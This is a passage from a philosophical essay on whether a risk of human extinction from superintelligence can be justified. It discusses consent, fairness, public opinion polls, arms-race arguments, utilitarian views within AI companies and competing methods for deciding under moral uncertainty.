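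Governments that permit a launch are also hard to classify, since they only allow a company to take the risk. Whatever a legislature decides, it will fail to prevent some deaths that it could have prevented. The distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them is therefore more useful to companies than to legislators, although most people think a state has a special duty to protect its citizens from each other. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reject the distinction.

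Someone who accepts it could try to build it into the calculation by giving extra weight to years of life that an act takes away. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of killing everyone if each person has 40 years left:

| Gain if all goes well | Equal weight | Years taken count 5 times | Years taken count 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 in 2,090 | 1 in 10,400 | 1 in 20,900 |
| 20 years | 33% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
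| 1,360 years | 97% | 87% | 77% |

A weight of five is just enough to reject the running example. But if AI could add the 1,360 years in Bostrom's model, even a weight of ten would permit a 77% risk of killing everyone. People who object to others gambling with their lives usually mean that they should have a say in the decision. No multiplier can represent that, because it only raises the benefit required to justify the risk.

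### Who gains and who bears the risk

Asking everyone's permission for every risk would make ordinary life impossible, since every car journey endangers pedestrians. We therefore need some way to tell which risks require a stronger justification. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson 2025) starts from the idea that imposing a risk always counts morally against an action. A person who stores explosives in a block of flats has done something wrong even if the explosives never go off. Hansson similarly holds that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, though sufficiently good reasons can override it.

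Knutsson thinks taking a risk requires stronger reasons when the possible harm is great, when the people in danger have not agreed to it, and when somebody else gets the benefit. An old hermit who swims in a dangerous lake for pleasure wrongs nobody. Risking another person's life to make yourself rich is much worse, because you choose the risk and collect the reward while they face the danger.

The purpose of the benefit matters too. Knutsson imagines driving a badly injured person to the hospital faster than is quite safe, to spare them a lifetime of pain. This seems right if the extra danger to pedestrians is slight, but it would be wrong to drive the same way merely to intensify a contented passenger's pleasure. He calls a benefit that relieves nothing bad a *pure benefit*, and thinks it is an especially poor reason to endanger others. Curing diseases with AI is like the drive to the hospital,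 though that comparison supports only a small added risk. Making comfortable people richer is closer to a pure benefit.

By these standards, the running example is about as fair as a dangerous policy can be. Everyone alive bears the same risk and receives the same week, so the policy is easier to justify than one that endangers the poor for the benefit of the rich. It still requires consent, because people who face the same odds may disagree about whether the benefit is worth the risk, as the taxi passengers show.

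AI is less fair because an extinction would kill everyone, while the owners and employees of AI companies stand to gain far more than most people. They also make many of the decisions. If companies had to pay for the risk in advance, at $10 million per life, they would owe $34 trillion for exposing 340 million Americans to a 1% risk of death. A company that had to pay this would probably spend more on safety research.

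Regulators already limit the risks that industry may impose on individuals. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that members of the public should have to tolerate for the wider good of society, and it expects companies to reduce the risk further where they reasonably can. The risk in the running example is also 1 in 10,000, but it comes only once rather than every year. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that many people are comfortable with chances of human extinction far above the limits for risks to a single life.

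Knutsson thinks measures against extinction should generally not increase the chance of severe suffering on a large scale, so he does not conclude that preventing extinction comes first. If humanity survives, some future people may suffer terribly, and they can't consent to that risk either. The people who would be happy in a good future would mostly not be the ones who would suffer in a bad one, so the benefit would not even go to those who bear the risk. His argument depends partly on his doubt that happiness has positive value at all, which few people share. But he is right that future people can't consent to any of our choices, including keeping humanity going. We therefore can't decide what to do from their lack of consent alone.

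### What the public says

Nobody has held a vote on superintelligence, but pollsters have asked Americans about the pace of AI. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was "about right" and 8% thought it was "too slow".

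This result does not seem to depend on forcing people to choose. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that also recorded people who were not sure. In that survey, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% said "about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly", and 16% were not sure.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans favored slowing AI development but not ending it. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the claim that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

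Few surveys ask how much risk people would accept in return for a benefit. One that did questioned 933 Australians for a technical report that its compilers dated 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, summarizes the results:

- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.
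- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- A majority would support a delay even if it lasted 50 years.
- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

The first answer is far more cautious than a calculation based on expected years of life. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 1% risk would shorten each person's expected life by about five months, and the extra 20 years are about 50 times as long. Patients often accept a 1% risk of death from an operation that is expected to add much less than 20 years to their lives. People who refuse may doubt that the benefits would arrive, care about humanity's survival as well as their own, or just dislike the question.

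Support for delay may be weaker than it looks, because Noetel's summary doesn't mention the people who would die during the wait. At the present rate, about 620 million people will die over ten years. Cutting the risk of extinction by 4.5 percentage points would save 360 million living people on average. AI could save only some of the 620 million, so delay may still be the better choice, but a fair question would include both numbers.

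The public might also be mistaken about the danger. Experts disagree about it by orders of magnitude, and most voters have not studied it. In polling by Public First, a research company, 44% of Americans did not know that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence, and only 23% thought it was a good idea to try. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People who had thought hard about a likely extinction would presumably rank AI higher.

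These findings support Häggström's complaint that the electorate is not well informed, but they do not help the companies much. Experts, who know more, are not clearly less worried. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Besides, even if a patient refuses an operation for a bad reason, the surgeon must either persuade the patient or not operate. The public's refusal is harder to defend as a right, since it also binds people who want the cure, but a company that thinks the public is wrong can still explain the risks and ask again.

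Opinion in a few rich countries is also not the consent of humanity. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a wider experiment, in which people in seven politically and economically diverse countries chose between possible sets of rules. They generally put safety before innovation and preferred international rules to national ones. The experiment concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so it is only indirect evidence of what people think about extinction risk.

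### If a rival builds it anyway

A company may answer that holding back would change nothing. David Krueger, an AI researcher, listed this attitude among the industry's motives when he testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee, describing it as "If we don't do it, somebody else will" (transcript on openparliament.ca). Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, rejects this excuse in *Dear AI Companies*, arguing that a company that truly believes its products might destroy humanity is morally bound to stop at once.

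The excuse has some merit if a careful company can take a careless one's place. Suppose a rival would build a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a more careful company could build one first with an 8% chance. If this stops the rival, it saves 160 million people on average. But if the rival builds its system as well, and the two risks are independent, the total risk rises to about 17%. So the argument works only for a company that is actually safer and whose success would stop others from going ahead. Each company can believe it meets these conditions, and by all hurrying to be first, they may create the race that each gives as its reason for hurrying.

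Governments make the same argument about other countries. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of mental work. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of some AI companies have called for a slowdown, but that President Trump has resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage.

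Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not even in a country's own interest. Supporters of racing think that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else. That would make the situation a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The middle column below gives the paper's illustration of this view. The last column, added here to show how the paper's objection works, assumes that the extra danger lowers each country's payoff by two points whenever either of them races.

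| What happens | Payoff to a country, ignoring the danger | Payoff with the danger |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | −2 |

If we leave out the danger, a country should always race. If we include it, the country should race only if its rival does, because when the rival holds back, holding back too gives the country 3 and racing gives it 2. Holding back is better on average as long as the chance that the rival will race is below one in three. The numbers are invented, but they show why a country's beliefs about its rival matter so much.

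Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think the danger is large. A country rushing to build AGI has less time to make its systems safe and may lose control of them. A rival that expects to be dominated may start a war to prevent it. Rapid changes could also destabilize one institution after another, or lead people to hand over power gradually. These dangers depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one must still address the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI would be able to dominate the others, which lowers the expected benefit of being first.

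A rival's decision also depends partly on what other countries do. A country that races gives its rivals a reason to race too, while agreements, inspections and carefully chosen threats can give them reasons to hold back. Krueger suggests controlling computer chips, because nobody can train the most advanced systems without huge numbers of them. Verification is the hard part, because a country that can't tell whether its rival is cheating may reasonably put the chance well above one in three. Even then, the rival's conduct justifies only steps that lower the total danger, not copying the rival's carelessness.

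Americans seem more concerned with keeping AI under human control than with competing with China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

### Utilitarians in AI companies

If a few companies decide for everyone, the moral views of the people inside them matter a great deal. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, charges that many of these people lean toward utilitarianism and might gamble with human survival because of it. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the essay was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. It also says that people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, hold leading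 positions at several AI companies.

The essay's argument begins with the total view. If AI systems can have experiences, their happiness counts as much as ours. There might also be far more of them than humans, and they might get much more happiness from the same resources. A utilitarian who had to choose between human survival and a universe full of happy machines might therefore choose the machines. In a paper the essay criticizes, Shulman and Bostrom discussed a compromise that would give such beings 99.99% of all resources and leave humans the rest. In the essay's hypothetical case, voters decide to keep humans in control, but employees release the AI anyway because they trust its values more than the voters'.

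The essay's evidence that anyone would do this is thin. It cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. He thinks another 5% accept it because they expect AI to be fitter to survive. These figures are one person's impressions, and being comfortable with an idea is different from acting on it. The essay also lists friendships, marriages and past employers, which show that people know each other but not what risks they would take. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

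The Effective Altruism Forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* calls the essay excellent, but commenters disagreed with much of the argument. One pointed out that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction. Utilitarians may also doubt that machines can be happy, or fear that they would be miserable. Another commenter argued that someone who wants a universe of happy machines has no reason to rush, because an AI with arbitrary goals would not try to make humans or machines happy. A third answered that such an AI might still look after its own well-being, though it might also wipe out humans.

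The reply about rushing is good. On the total view, even a very long delay loses only a small part of a long future, so a consistent total utilitarian should be among the most patient people in the industry. The charge is stronger if the machines are likely to flourish whether or not humans survive, because safety research that protected only humans would then add little to the total, and a utilitarian might not think it worth much delay.

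Readers also objected that the essay treats impartiality as false because it can lead to unwelcome conclusions. Impartial concern would have been unwelcome to slave owners too. The essay's alternative, *Eigenism*, weights each person's well-being by how closely it is connected to one's own. One reader noted that in the paper on this theory, the family dog counts for about 75% as much as all strangers from different cultures combined. If that is correct, Eigenism is a poor guide for a technology that affects every culture.

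The concern about authority remains even if the essay is wrong about utilitarianism. An executive who would accept a 20% risk of extinction for the chance to live a thousand years is just as dangerous as one who would accept it for the sake of happy machines, and neither has asked the rest of us. The essay suggests that the US government might block the influence of utilitarians in AI companies, but that would mean judging employees by their moral beliefs, which they could easily hide. A legal limit on the risk that any company may impose would restrain everyone, whatever their moral beliefs, so nobody would need to identify the utilitarians.

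## What should someone do who is unsure which view is right?

A person may think it likely that only living people count and still think the total view might be correct. Philosophers use the term *moral uncertainty* for doubt about which moral theory is true. This doubt would remain even if everyone knew exactly how dangerous AI was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a dispute among seventeenth-century theologians over this problem. The Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were more permissive and might allow an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it.

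Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, think people should do what the true moral principles require, whatever they believe about morality. But nobody can follow that advice without knowing which principles are true, and it seems reckless to ignore a suspicion that an act is terribly wrong.

### Ninety percent against ten

The best-known proposal is to treat moral doubt like doubt about facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that we should *maximize expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For each option, we multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by our confidence in that theory, then add the results. We choose the option with the highest total.

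In one case, Susan thinks it as likely as not that a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both. She should surely choose the third, even though she knows it isn't the best option on either view.

Suppose someone is 90% confident that only living people count and 10% confident in the total view. They expect 10¹⁶ future people, each living for a century, unless humanity dies out. In the running example:

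- Both views count the effect on living people, a net gain of 121 million years of life.
- Only the total view counts the 10¹² future lives lost in expectation, which come to 100 trillion years.
- At 10% confidence, that loss has a weight of 10 trillion years.

The weighted loss is more than 80,000 times the gain, so this person should refuse the policy despite being 90% confident that it is good. They should refuse even if their confidence in the total view is only about 1 in 800,000.

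The result depends on the size of the future:

| Expected future lives | Verdict at 10% confidence in the total view | Confidence needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | Accept | 40% |
| 40 billion | Accept | 30% |
| 1 trillion | Refuse | 1.2% |
| 10¹⁶ | Refuse | About 1 in 800,000 |

Someone with 10% confidence in the total view should refuse if they expect more than about 120 billion future lives, ten times the threshold for someone certain of it. A person who expects the population to dwindle could therefore take the total view seriously and still accept the week.

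### Why the total view tends to win

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, argue that, quite generally in population ethics, a view can decide what someone should do even if they have little confidence in it. In their main example, living people can give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. Humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The sacrifice equals seven million lifetimes, and the lower risk saves 700 million future lives on average. The total view therefore favors safety 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view favors taking the risk. Anyone whose confidence in the total view is more than about 1% of their confidence in the person-affecting view should choose safety.

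As the number of possible future people grows, the amount at stake on the total view grows without limit. On a person-affecting view it stays the same, because the number of living people doesn't change. On views that rank outcomes by average well-being, or that give extra people less and less value, it cannot rise above a fixed limit. So if the future is large enough, the total view will determine the choice for anyone who has any confidence in it above zero.

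*Critical-level* views are the one partial exception to this argument. On these views, a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above some level, and makes the world worse if it is below. The stakes on these views also grow with the population. If someone divides their 10% confidence into 8% in the total view and 2% in a critical-level view, the two together work like 10% confidence in a single view whose critical level is a fifth as high. This makes little difference if future people live well. But if their lives are mediocre, or if the person has enough confidence in a very high critical level, a large future counts as a loss, and the same arithmetic favors accepting the risk of catastrophe.

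Greaves and Ord also set aside theories that can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, as well as moral principles that aren't about which outcomes are better. Their result therefore doesn't cover limited aggregation or the view that nobody may impose such a risk without consent.

### Theories without a common scale

The calculation assumed that a year of a living person's life is worth the same on both views. That is reasonable here because the views agree about what makes a life go well and disagree only about whose lives count. Other theories may share nothing to base a common scale on.

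Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with two possible populations, one of four people with a well-being of 50 each and one of sixteen people with 25 each. The larger population is better by 200 units on the total view, and the smaller is better by 25 on the average view. Someone evenly divided between the views would apparently choose the larger population. But the average view doesn't fix the size of its unit. If we multiply all its values by a million, it still ranks the options the same way, but the same person would now choose the smaller population.

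Comparing theories is even harder when one of them is about rights. Someone who thinks it wrong to endanger people without their consent would have to say whether that wrong is as bad as losing a million years of life or a trillion, and they can't work that out from a theory of consent. Partly because theories may not be comparable, van de Poel concludes in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that expected choiceworthiness is not an appropriate way to decide which risks are acceptable.

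Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, add that the method leaves almost no room for acts that are good but optional. In their example, you can stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers by putting your legs in its path. Most people think this would be heroic but not required. But the method nearly always selects a single option, so it would either require you to sacrifice your legs or forbid it. Similarly, if someone is confident that giving up the week for future generations is optional, a little confidence in the total view could still make it a duty.

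### When the highest stakes always win

The method also lets a very improbable theory determine what we do. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Hardly anyone believes this, but insects are so numerous that a tiny suspicion that it is true could dominate a person's life. This is fanaticism again, except that the small probability is of a theory being true rather than of an event happening.

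Greaves and Ord accept that some results of this kind count against the method. For example, a tiny suspicion that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should not affect what anyone does. But they think concern about extinction is more like home insurance, which people sensibly buy although the chance of a claim is well under 1%. Every theory of population has an implication that most people find hard to believe, so an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% confidence in the total view or a critical-level view. At 1% confidence in the total view, the policy in the running example fails if we expect more than about 1.2 trillion future lives.

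This is a good reply to the charge that the total view is too improbable to matter. It is a weaker reply to the worry that one huge number settles everything. If a person also had 10% confidence in a view on which the long future is as bad as the total view takes it to be good, the two would cancel out, and the effects on living people would decide the result. Greaves and Ord find an exact reversal of the total view completely implausible, but someone who expects great suffering in the future may reach a similar conclusion without one.

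### Following the most credible theory

The simplest alternative is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible and ignore the rest. A person who is 90% confident that only living people count would accept the week, however large the future might be. This rule, known as My Favorite Theory, needs no common scale and isn't fanatical. But it would give the same answer at 51% confidence, even if the person had 49% confidence in a theory that considers the policy a catastrophe.

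If the person follows the view they find most likely, their choice also depends on how we count views. Suppose their 90% confidence in the person-affecting view is divided equally among ten versions of it, which disagree about unusual cases but all favor the policy. Each version then has 9%, so the total view, with 10%, becomes the most likely and the person must refuse the policy. They can avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, which is again to accept, but that rule also ignores how much is at stake.

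Johan Gustafsson once defended My Favorite Theory but has since given it up. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he shows that following it can lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices according to every theory they find at all credible.

### Giving each theory equal influence

Another approach is to rescale the theories so that none counts for more merely because it involves larger numbers. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every theory. The running example has only two options, so the gap between accepting and refusing is one unit on each view. Accepting has a weight of 0.9 and refusing 0.1, so this approach favors accepting the policy.

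However, an irrelevant option can change the result. Suppose somebody also proposes to shorten every living person's life by a year, with no benefit and no effect on future people. If only living people count, this is by far the worst option, and the policy's gain of 5.5 days is only 1.5% of the gap between best and worst. On the total view, the policy is still the worst option, because the new proposal would take away only 8 billion years of life. Accepting the policy now has a weight of about 0.013 against 0.1 for refusing it, so adding a proposal that nobody would adopt has reversed the decision.

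Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest equalizing the spread of each theory's values over all possible options, not just the available ones. This removes the influence of the latest proposal, but there are infinitely many possible options and no obvious way to decide how much each should count. Gustafsson argues that his objection about series of choices also applies to this method.

### A parliament of theories

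Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed a third alternative, the *moral parliament*. We imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. In the running example, 90 delegates represent the view that only living people count and 10 represent the total view.

Under simple majority rule, the 90 delegates could ignore the ten. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates should bargain as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. After the bargaining, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice that there is no lottery, but because these delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they don't.

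If the only options are to accept or refuse, the policy wins by 90 votes to 10. But a modified policy might give everyone five and a half days instead of seven, with a risk of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The majority expects a net gain of 5.5 days per person from the original policy, so a 90% chance of getting it is worth only about 5 days. The modified policy is worth 5.35 days, so the majority should agree to it. The minority would rather have no risk, but greatly prefers the modified policy to a 90% chance of the original. Expected choiceworthiness would reject both versions if 10¹⁶ future lives were at stake.

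Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate and vote with a mathematical model of bargaining. The result depends heavily on what happens if bargaining fails. If each side then gets its worst available outcome, the solution to the original choice is a lottery with a 90% chance of adopting the policy. If the policy just doesn't go ahead, the total view's delegates have no reason to agree to it and can block it however few they are. Nobody has found a principled way to choose between these two assumptions about failure.

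It also matters whether the delegates settle one question at a time. In another example, Jenny is evenly divided between two theories. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. One theory makes the first decision much more important, and the other makes the second much more important. If she takes the decisions separately, the model has her toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, each side gives way on the question it cares less about, so she lets two die and funds the work on extinction. A small party that cares above all about extinction could similarly win on that question by conceding many others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is a defect that the result depends on how decisions are grouped, and they tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness.

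Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe a simpler compromise that philanthropists often use, which is to divide their money among causes roughly in proportion to their confidence in the theories that support each one. A government could divide its research budget this way, but it cannot limit a risk of extinction to a tenth of the future.

Replying to a reader of his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that the person-affecting stance might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". If so, his launch dates are one party's opening position. In his basic model, that party would lose little by waiting a few years longer, so delegates for future generations would have a good chance of winning the extra delay.

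### Keeping the choice open

A person who can't choose between these methods may still be able to postpone the decision. A choice that keeps other options open has *option value*, because we may later learn something that changes our minds. People can refuse the week today and accept it in ten years, but they can't reconsider if they accept it and die out. The same reasoning applies to doubts about whether the future will be good. If humanity survives and concludes that it should not continue, it can stop having children, though the people who create a terrible future may be the least likely to reach that conclusion.

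In the running example, people would lose very little under this option. About 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait and miss the extra week. Averaged over everyone now alive, the expected loss is about ten hours. Even someone 90% confident that only living people count might accept that loss in exchange for a decade of further thought.

However, further thought may not settle anything. Greaves and Ord point out that we cannot wait until our moral uncertainty is resolved, because doing nothing is itself a choice. The option value of waiting comes from what people can learn during the delay and their willingness to act on it. If nobody learned anything during a ten-year pause, they would face the same decision at the end.

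With AI, waiting may also lead to deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A government can lift a ban on AI in its tenth year, but it can't bring back a patient who died in the third, and for that patient the loss is as permanent as extinction would be.

Deaths during a delay and extinction are both permanent losses, but they differ in size. Suppose that superintelligence could save everyone who would otherwise die, and that ten years of research would make a dangerous launch completely safe. During those ten years, 620 million of the people now alive, or 7.75%, would die. Someone who counts only the living should wait if launching now carries a risk of extinction above 7.75%. For a one-year delay, the threshold is about 0.8%. For someone who has 10% confidence in the total view, expects 10¹⁶ future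 lives and maximizes expected choiceworthiness, the ten-year delay is worthwhile at any risk above about 1 in 1.6 million.
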